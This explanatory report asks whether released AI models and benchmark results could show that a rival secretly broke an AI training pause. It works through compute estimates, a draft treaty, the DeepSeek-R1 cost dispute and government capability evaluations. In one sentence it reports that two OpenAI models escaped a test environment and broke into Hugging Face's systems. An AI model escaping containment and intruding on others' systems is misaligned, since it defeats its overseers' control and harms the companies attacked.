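# Released models and capability demonstrations as evidence that a rival broke an AI pause

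## What an AI pause would forbid and what a rival's model can show

An AI pause is an agreement between states, or a pair of reciprocal pledges, not to train AI models beyond a stated limit. No states have agreed to one. Most discussion of the idea concerns the United States and China, where most of the leading developers work. A recurring difficulty is that each side would want to know whether the other was secretly training beyond the limit. The other side's products could provide evidence. If a company in a state that has joined a pause releases a model far stronger than anyone expected, the rival state may conclude that the company broke the limit. Whether that conclusion is correct depends on what the pause forbids.

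### Training and training compute

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of general text, and developers adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. The later stages, called post-training, shape the model's skills and behaviour. Developers train the model on worked examples of good answers, or let it attempt problems in mathematics and programming and reinforce the attempts that succeed.

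Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into all this. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. For pre-training, engineers use a standard approximation:

C = 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. N counts only active parameters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the idle ones add almost no compute.

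Pre-training a model with 10 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. To reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would need to train the same model on about 17 trillion tokens, or a model ten times as large on 1.7 trillion. Those two models would probably not perform equally well despite using the same training compute, so performance cannot be converted precisely into compute even when methods are fixed. The formula also omits some computation. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model must generate attempts before the developer can reinforce any of them, which takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. An agreement would have to state whether those operations count.

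### Capability bans and training bans

A state could promise that nobody on its territory will build a model with a particular capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. Under such a capability ban, a rival's model doing this in front of witnesses would directly show a breach. Observers would only need to check that the model did the work itself and that the rival built it, without inferring anything about chips or data.

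The state could instead promise not to carry out any training run above a compute threshold. A forbidden run would take place in a data centre and be over, perhaps for months, by the time anyone outside saw the model. A demonstration is therefore only circumstantial evidence of a violation, because the accuser sees that the model is very good and infers that its developer used more operations than the agreement allows.

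*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, contains a draft treaty with a detailed training ban. The treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement. A developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP must report it in advance and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so the 10-billion-parameter model above would need their approval. Smaller runs need no permission. The 10²⁴ limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the drafters' count 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year.

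The same draft also contains a capability ban. Its first article forbids artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one will settle a compliance dispute by demonstrating that capability. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer could therefore break a capability ban by accident. The drafters settle for limiting the number of operations in a training run as a proxy, because a developer can count those before it starts.

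Another reason to stop models at the training stage is that trained models are easy to run and copy. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The parameters of the largest open-weight models (models whose parameters the developer publishes) take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. No state could satisfy another that it had deleted every copy. Proof that a rival has broken a capability ban therefore comes after the dangerous model exists, when it is hardest to contain.

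However, the link between compute and capability changes over time, because software progress reduces the training compute needed to reach a given capability each year. Scher and colleagues expect that models trained at their limit will become more capable, potentially much more, before any such agreement takes effect. If software progress continued during a pause, a model trained within the limit in the third year might outperform a model that would have exceeded the limit in the first.

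The Scher draft would restrict research as well as compute. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods from an approved list, and inspectors who found a novel method in such a run would treat it as evidence of forbidden research. If a pause sets only a compute threshold, "we found a better algorithm" is a complete defence for a rival that stayed below it, so an accuser has a harder case. Under the Scher draft, the same explanation would come close to admitting to forbidden research.

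### From a release to a charge of cheating

Suppose two states have agreed on a plain threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. A year later a company in one of them releases a model that outdoes every model the other state knows to be lawful. Spelled out, the accusation would go like this:

1. The company released the model while the pause was in force.
2. On trustworthy tests, the model reaches a certain level of capability.
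3. With known methods, reaching that level takes more training compute than the threshold allows.
4. No innocent explanation accounts for the difference.
5. Therefore the company probably carried out a secret run, meaning a training run above the threshold that it hid.

The release is public, but the training date is what matters legally, and a company may hold a finished model for months before releasing it. The capability in line 2 has to be measured, and a developer can make a model look better than it is by training it on the test questions. Line 3 rests on the accuser's own experience. Its engineers know what resources they would need to build such a model, but that estimate depends on their own methods and may be a poor guide to what another developer would need.

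The argument depends mostly on line 4, which is hard to establish because it has to rule out an open-ended list of other explanations. The company may have had more efficient algorithms. It may have trained on the outputs of a stronger foreign model (distillation), built on a model from before the pause, or let the model work for longer on each answer. The accuser can rule out only the explanations it has thought of. Line 5 does not follow by logic even if everything above it looks solid. The "probably" depends partly on how often a rival that kept its word would have produced a surprise of this size anyway.

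A state that could see every AI chip in the world would not need to infer a violation from a rival's models, but small clusters of chips may be hard to find. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 160 of them would take about ten weeks and cost about $5 million. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with around 10,000 H100s. They say it is unclear whether the services could locate one with 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A training run just over the 10²⁴ limit could therefore well go unnoticed, and outsiders might first learn of it from the finished model.

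But a run just over the limit adds little capability, and the finished model would hardly stand out from lawful ones. A rival that wanted a commanding lead and used 10²⁶ FLOP to get it would need about 16,000 chips for the same ten weeks, and the other side could probably find a site that large without looking at any model. Surprising capability and chip tracking are therefore weakest as evidence for roughly the same runs, those just over the limit. The overlap is not exact, because a rival can spread a larger run over more months or use better algorithms to get more capability from each operation.

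A state that overlooks a secret training run would go on restraining itself while its rival pulls ahead, but a false accusation could wreck the agreement. Under the Scher draft, enforcement begins with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions and can escalate to other means of disrupting the suspected project, so the draft also commits the parties to a dispute process intended to keep such actions to a minimum. The accused state could try to clear itself by opening its training records or admitting inspectors, if it were willing.

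### Calls for a verified slowdown in 2026

Until 2026 these questions mainly concerned specialists. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and put the number of signatories at 1,224. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to experts cited in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories appealed to government because no single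 company can credibly slow down alone without ceding ground to less cautious rivals. Anthropic, some of whose employees signed, had written in a report quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that a real pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had.

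Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The essay sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and, where possible, coordination with authoritarian governments "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training, so the essay does not propose a pause in the strict sense. But the verification problem hardly changes because, as Barnett notes, a government needs largely the same machinery to slow or steer AI development as to halt it.

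Beijing rejected the essay within two days. Amodei had urged cooperation, but he had also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quoted China's commerce ministry as calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI"; ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) attributed the official rebuttal to the Foreign Ministry. The state-backed Global Times, in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), reported technology commentator Xiang Ligang's complaint that Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

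Whether or not that complaint is fair, a government that already suspects a slowdown is meant to contain it will not readily accept that its companies must have cheated because their model is too good, and will want evidence of a training run.

Washington was also reluctant to pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause because China would not (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions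 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither meeting produced a limit on training.

No AI pause has taken effect yet, so there are no violations to study. There is, however, a record of how governments, companies and analysts reacted when a rival's model was better than they expected. The most instructive case is the reaction to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025.

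## The accusations against DeepSeek-R1 and what the figures supported

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, began inside High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. High-Flyer bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export. It made DeepSeek a separate company in May 2023 and funded it without outside investors, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis.

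### From a technical report to a market fall

In December 2024 DeepSeek released an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, and described its training in unusual detail in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024). It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China to comply with American export rules. It computes as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, so pre-training took about 55 days. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, and it immediately warned that this figure left out all earlier research and trial runs.

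The report drew little public attention. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by training V3's base model with reinforcement learning, so that the model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In DeepSeek's own tests R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with 79.2% for o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60.

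A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% and the company lost more than $589 billion in market value (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*). Berger (2025) cited Forbes as saying that no public company had ever lost so much in a day. The shares recovered about half of the fall the next day.

By then the $5.6 million figure was being quoted without its context. That evening, in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, McKenna (2025) reported in Fortune that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of what o1 had reportedly cost. But DeepSeek had not yet published any cost for R1. The figure was for V3 and covered one successful training run.

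A single training run is weak evidence of a programme's size. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 10,000 H800s, among other chips. The H800s alone could supply 88 million chip-hours in a year, and V3's reported total is about 3% of that. The two companies could have used the rest for experiments, failed runs, serving customers or trading shares without changing the V3 figure. Patel and colleagues put the company's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

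Within days, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a fairer comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered better than V3. V3's training run was probably less than ten times cheaper than Sonnet's. The far larger ratios in circulation compared DeepSeek's single run with everything American companies spent. Many people who believed the figure and many who called it a lie made this same mistake.

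### Four accusations

The best-known accusation came from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Wang accepted that R1 was as good as DeepSeek claimed, because Scale AI had tested it. But he told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s", and added that DeepSeek could not talk about them because of American export controls. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. McKenna quotes no evidence from either of them.

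On 31 January Patel and colleagues published an estimate that looks similar but covers a mix of chips. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H100s and about 10,000 H800s. Hopper is Nvidia's name for a generation of chips that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a weaker model that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. Amodei had also spoken of "50,000 H100's" in interviews, but he corrected himself in a footnote to his essay, explaining that he had assumed "Hopper" meant H100. *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok's overview from Stanford, gave the same number, but for H800s, at a cost of $50 million, or $1,000 a chip. Amodei valued the mixed 50,000 at around $1 billion.

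Wang had accused DeepSeek, in one sentence, of having more chips than it admitted and of obtaining them illegally. The second accusation depends on the type of chip and the date of sale. H100s had been off limits to China since their release, so any that DeepSeek held must have been smuggled, as Amodei pointed out. H800s were legal until October 2023. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s rather than 50,000, the alleged smuggling would be four-fifths smaller but still serious. In June 2025 American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s acquired after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Reuters repeated both statements in September, in a story carried by CTV News, without settling which was right.

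Some accused DeepSeek of understating the compute used for V3, and others accused it of copying. Gavin Baker, a hedge fund manager, thought DeepSeek probably could not have trained R1 without access to OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues also wrote that some of the training data seemed to come from those models.

If a pause only limited training compute, the only accusation that would matter is that DeepSeek understated its compute. Smuggling chips breaks American law, which China never agreed to follow. Training on OpenAI's outputs breaks OpenAI's terms of service, and an accused developer could even cite distillation in its defence, to explain how it built a capable model with less compute. A large stock of chips shows that a secret run was possible. On SemiAnalysis's numbers, 20,000 H800s and H100s in one place could have repeated V3's pre-training in under six days. But owning undeclared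 chips would break the agreement only if it also required each side to declare its chips.

A company can own 50,000 chips and still train a model on 2,048 of them, so the claim about chips does not rebut the claim about cost. Commentators in January 2025 mostly confused these charges and used one to rebut the other.

### Epoch AI's reconstruction

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, examined the charge of understated compute soon after R1's release and found it implausible. Its argument starts from C ≈ 6ND. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active:

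6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI then checked whether the chips DeepSeek named could have done this in the time it reported. It assumed that an H800 can perform at most 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used, so 2,048 of them could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 55 days. The run needed 3.3 × 10²⁴, or about 23% of that maximum. This share, called utilisation, never comes near 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If utilisation had come out at 90%, DeepSeek's figures could not all have been true.

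Given the 23% figure, Epoch AI thought the run's high cost was the harder thing to explain. The likely reason is that V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers have 256 small sub-networks, called experts, plus one that every token uses, and each token goes to only 8 of the 256. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips must keep passing tokens to one another. Epoch AI calculated that delivering the tokens to their experts once would take more than 11 days if all the traffic went over the cluster's slower links. The results also have to travel back, and both steps are repeated when the developer computes the adjustments to the parameters. Without countermeasures, the communication alone could have taken longer than 55 days. DeepSeek did much of the communication while the chips were calculating and kept much of the rest on faster links.

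Another developer's figures give a rough cross-check. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists Apertus-70B, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active, which its developers trained on about 15 trillion tokens in roughly 6 million chip-hours. By the same formula, that is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1.05 × 10¹⁸ per chip-hour, compared with 1.23 × 10¹⁸ for V3's pre-training. The Apertus team used H200s, whose peak computing speed is about the same as that of H800s. DeepSeek's slightly higher rate is unsurprising because the chips can process 8-bit numbers up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

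All of this shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another, but not that they are true. Anyone who downloads V3 can confirm the number of parameters, but the numbers of tokens, chips and days rest on DeepSeek's word. Amodei made the same point in a footnote, while saying that he took the figure at face value. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens with 4,096 chips and halved both numbers in its report, the calculated utilisation would still be 23%. Epoch AI's method would detect a developer that understated its chips but not its data, and would miss one that understated both in proportion.

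*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates the amount of training data using a well-known rule of thumb that a developer gets the most from its compute with about 20 training tokens per parameter. For 671 billion parameters, this gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the reported 14.8 trillion, and a run of about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. The agreement makes 14.8 trillion look like an ordinary choice, but it does not rule out a larger number, because developers often go far beyond the rule. Apertus-70B, for example, was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter.

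Epoch AI had less to go on for R1's reinforcement learning, where the compute depends on how many answers the model writes and how long they are. DeepSeek's paper showed about 8,000 training steps and answers averaging around 4,000 tokens, but the January version did not state how many answers the model wrote per step. Epoch AI borrowed the settings from an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, and allowed 8 operations per active parameter per token:

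8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × (37 × 10⁹) × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

That is less than a fifth of the pre-training compute, and Epoch AI estimated that it cost about $1 million. Epoch named the borrowed settings as the biggest uncertainty and suggested that the result might be double the true figure.

### Why the model looked too good for its compute

The suspicion had a reasonable basis. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had used around twice as much compute as V3, yet V3 clearly beat it on benchmarks. Someone judging by Llama would have concluded that V3 needed well over 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that DeepSeek was hiding at least half of its training compute. That inference from capability to compute was wrong, or at least nobody has been able to support it.

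Epoch AI's explanation is that Meta had used older methods. Llama 3 70B uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token. V3 has almost ten times as many parameters to store what it learns, but uses only about half as much computation per token. DeepSeek had also changed how its model uses earlier text. Its own experiments showed substantial gains from this change, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those results. Better training data may also have contributed, but outsiders knew little about it.

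V3's mixture-of-experts design can explain why it took far fewer chip-hours to train than a comparable Meta model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B, about 11 times as many, for a model that performed about as well or worse. Meta trained on a similar amount of text, but its model uses 405 billion parameters for every token, also about 11 times V3's 37 billion. DeepSeek could reach its total without extraordinary engineering or hidden chips by training a model that performed well while using few parameters at a time, and the published weights show that V3 has that structure.

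Amodei argued that the result should not have surprised anyone who followed the trend in training costs. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year. American companies had trained their comparable models roughly a year earlier, so an equally good model should have cost three to four times less by then. V3 was somewhat worse, by a factor he generously put at two, so a cost about eight times lower would have been "totally normal". He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best", even on its own figures. Amodei had an interest in this conclusion because he was campaigning for tighter export controls, which are easier to justify if DeepSeek had plenty of chips and achieved nothing extraordinary. But his argument can be checked against public prices and benchmarks, and he accepted the low figure for V3, which an American competitor might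 have preferred to dispute.

OpenAI later reported a run of similar size. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, the company trained its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2.1 million H100-hours, fewer than DeepSeek had reported for V3.

### What DeepSeek disclosed in September 2025

On 17 September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its supplement gave the cost of the reinforcement learning for the first time. R1-Zero in the table below is an experimental model that DeepSeek trained almost entirely by trial and error. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's answers to help make R1.

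| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | December 2024 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 | December 2024 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | December 2024 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | September 2025 |
| Creating training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 | September 2025 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | September 2025 |

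The six lines add up to $5.87 million, so Fortune's "under $6 million" for R1 was about right for the final runs, although it had no basis in DeepSeek's publications when Fortune printed it. The old confusion then returned with a smaller number. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek* gave the cost of training the model as $294,000, which is the sum of only the last three lines, but The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* pointed out that the figure left out V3.

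These disclosures make it possible to check several early claims. Patel and colleagues had written that DeepSeek's silence about R1's compute was "not an accident", because the true figure would show that the company had more chips than its public account implied. DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s for about 12 days in all. Amodei had guessed that R1 was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed, and on these figures he was right. Epoch AI had assumed 65,536 answers per training step, but Guo and colleagues used 512, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The run was somewhat longer than Epoch AI had assumed, but the model still wrote only about a hundredth as many answers in total. Epoch AI's cost estimate was only about five times too high, presumably because the answers were longer and the chips ran less efficiently than it had assumed.

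These are again DeepSeek's own numbers, so they are not enough to clear DeepSeek. DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models for peer review, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes. That adds limited support, because testing a finished model can confirm how well it performs but not how many hours the chips ran. Some support also comes from another Chinese developer, MiniMax, which reported three weeks of reinforcement learning on the same number of H800s for a model of comparable size, at a cost of about $530,000.

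The better evidence comes from other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for Nature, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that these attempts suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough to work without OpenAI's outputs, though he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had not used them. A replication can show that DeepSeek could have built the model without those outputs, but not that it did. It also does not reduce the uncertainty about how much compute went into V3.

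DeepSeek told the referees of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. In the paper's supplement, it conceded that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included this text intentionally. DeepSeek has not published the data, so outsiders cannot check these claims.

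Of the accusations made in January, Wang's claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s did not hold up as stated, though DeepSeek clearly had far more chips than the 2,048 it used for V3. Critics were right that $5.6 million was not the cost of the programme, as DeepSeek itself had written in December. The smuggling charge remains disputed. The charge that would matter under a pause is that DeepSeek hid training compute. Mok found no substantive evidence of this in early 2025, and DeepSeek's later disclosures contained nothing to support it.

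### What a government could have known in the first week

If the United States and China had agreed to a compute threshold before DeepSeek trained V3, and American officials had needed to assess R1 by 27 January, they could have done the main calculation without SemiAnalysis or the Nature paper. The weights, the V3 report and the first R1 paper were all public by 20 January, and an engineer could have used them to calculate V3's training compute, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in a few minutes.

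That number's usefulness would have depended on the threshold. Under the Scher draft treaty, officials would have had nothing to infer, because by DeepSeek's own figures V3 was well above the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But a developer bound by that treaty would have been very unlikely to publish such figures, so officials would have had only the weights and the model's performance to work from.

With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the published figures would have put V3 well inside the limit. To hide a breach, DeepSeek would have had to understate its training data about threefold, since a model with 37 billion active parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP at about 45 trillion tokens. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported, a run of that size would have taken about 8 million chip-hours, which the 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate could have supplied in about five weeks. Officials could not have ruled this out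 in January 2025, but they would have had no positive reason to believe it, since V3's known design and the general trend in costs already explained its performance. With a threshold of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a breach would have required only about 20% more training than DeepSeek reported, and officials could not have detected a discrepancy of that size from anything public in that first week.

The most publicized evidence would have been nearly worthless for judging whether a pause had been broken. Wang, who made the claim, was a businessman who spoke of AI as a war that America had to win, and Musk, who endorsed it, was a competitor. Neither addressed how many operations had gone into the model. The fall in Nvidia's shares showed only that investors were surprised. President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry and also "very much a positive development", but he had no agreement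 to enforce. A president who had just held American companies back under a pause might have reacted differently.

Careful analysis could have misled the officials too. In January, Epoch AI published an estimate, with its assumptions stated, that put the first phase of R1's reinforcement learning at six times the Scher draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. The chip-hours that DeepSeek later published suggest that the training was under the limit. In a separate study of research spending, Epoch AI assumes that an H800 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of this. On those assumptions, R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours come to between 2 × 10²² and 7 × 10²² FLOP. The January estimate depended on a guess about how many answers the model wrote at each step, and a government that relied on it would have accused DeepSeek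 of a serious breach.

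## Measuring what a rival's model can do

A government that suspects a secret training run must first establish how capable the rival's model is. Developers usually report a model's capability as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. A single benchmark is a poor guide because it stops separating the best models once they all score near 100%, and because developers can choose which benchmarks to publish. Evaluators therefore combine the results of many benchmarks into one number.

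### From test scores to a capability level

The main American evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It uses a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams whose questions differ in difficulty. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

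p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, its probability p of solving the task is 50%. A model with capability θ = 1 solves a task of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and a task of difficulty 3 about 12%.

CAISI estimates θ and δ together by finding the values that best fit a large table of which models solved which tasks. Tasks that only strong models solve come out as difficult, and models that solve difficult tasks come out as strong. Evaluators can compare two models that did mostly different tasks, as long as enough other models did both sets. CAISI converts θ into points that resemble chess ratings. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10, so a lead of D points multiplies them by 10^(D/400).

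Epoch AI publishes a similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of a whole benchmark, and α describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. Because the formula needs only overall scores, Epoch AI can use other people's published results. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of the software tasks a model could complete. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a score.

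Both methods assume that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say this is false and that they assumed it for simplicity. Their formula predicted most scores fairly well, but Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark. Several of them did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on it. Developers concentrate on different skills, so a model can look surprisingly strong in one field without being strong overall.

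### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight successor to V3 and R1. It downloaded the model, ran it on its own rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty setup. It used nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
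|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond: 285 security challenges | 32% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported bugs | 74% | 81% | 79% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench: rewriting tools in another programming language | 44% | 78% | 60% | 41% |
| Science | FrontierScience: olympiad and research problems | 74% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level questions | 90% | 96% | 91% | 87% |
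| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 46% | 79% | 63% | no result |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 100% | 92% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 94% | 92% |
| **All** | **Combined score** | **800 ± 28** | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **749 ± 46** |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are OpenAI models, and Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's. The questions in PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held out, meaning they are not public and a developer should not be able to train on them. The ARC-AGI-2 set is only "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen it. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the challenges.

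GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 14. GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 solves it half the time, and about 61% of the time if V4 solves it 10% of the time. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so V4's capability lag (the time by which it trailed the leading models) was about eight months. DeepSeek's own tests had shown V4 performing on a level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

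The scores for V4 and Opus 4.6 show where the six-month difference came from. The two models are close on the science tests, and V4 is slightly ahead on all three mathematics contests. Most of Opus 4.6's lead comes from PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the security challenges, where V4 trails by 14 to 17 percentage points. DeepSeek's technical report featured none of those three.

If a pause had been in force, a government relying on DeepSeek's figures would have seen a rival suddenly close most of the gap and might have suspected a secret training run. It would have seen nothing unusual in CAISI's figures, since CAISI also estimated that American models usually lead Chinese ones by about eight months.

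Much the same happened with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6. Its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

### Objections and rival estimates

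CAISI is part of a government that wants its own country's companies to win. When it tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates". The government has since renamed the centre. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its mandate, which includes assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards. In a Hacker News discussion started by enraged_camel, a commenter pointed out that V4 did worst on tests CAISI had built itself, and offered the uncharitable reading that American models win on benchmarks only the American government can run.

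The scores don't support that reading very well. V4 trailed by as much on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from a private foundation, as it did on PortBench. CAISI also says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not pick them by their results. The commenter assumed the security challenges were private, but CAISI describes them as public. Still, DeepSeek cannot inspect PortBench or repeat the test. In a dispute over a pause, an accused state could reasonably reject a secret test written by its accuser. But if the accuser published the questions, developers could train on them.

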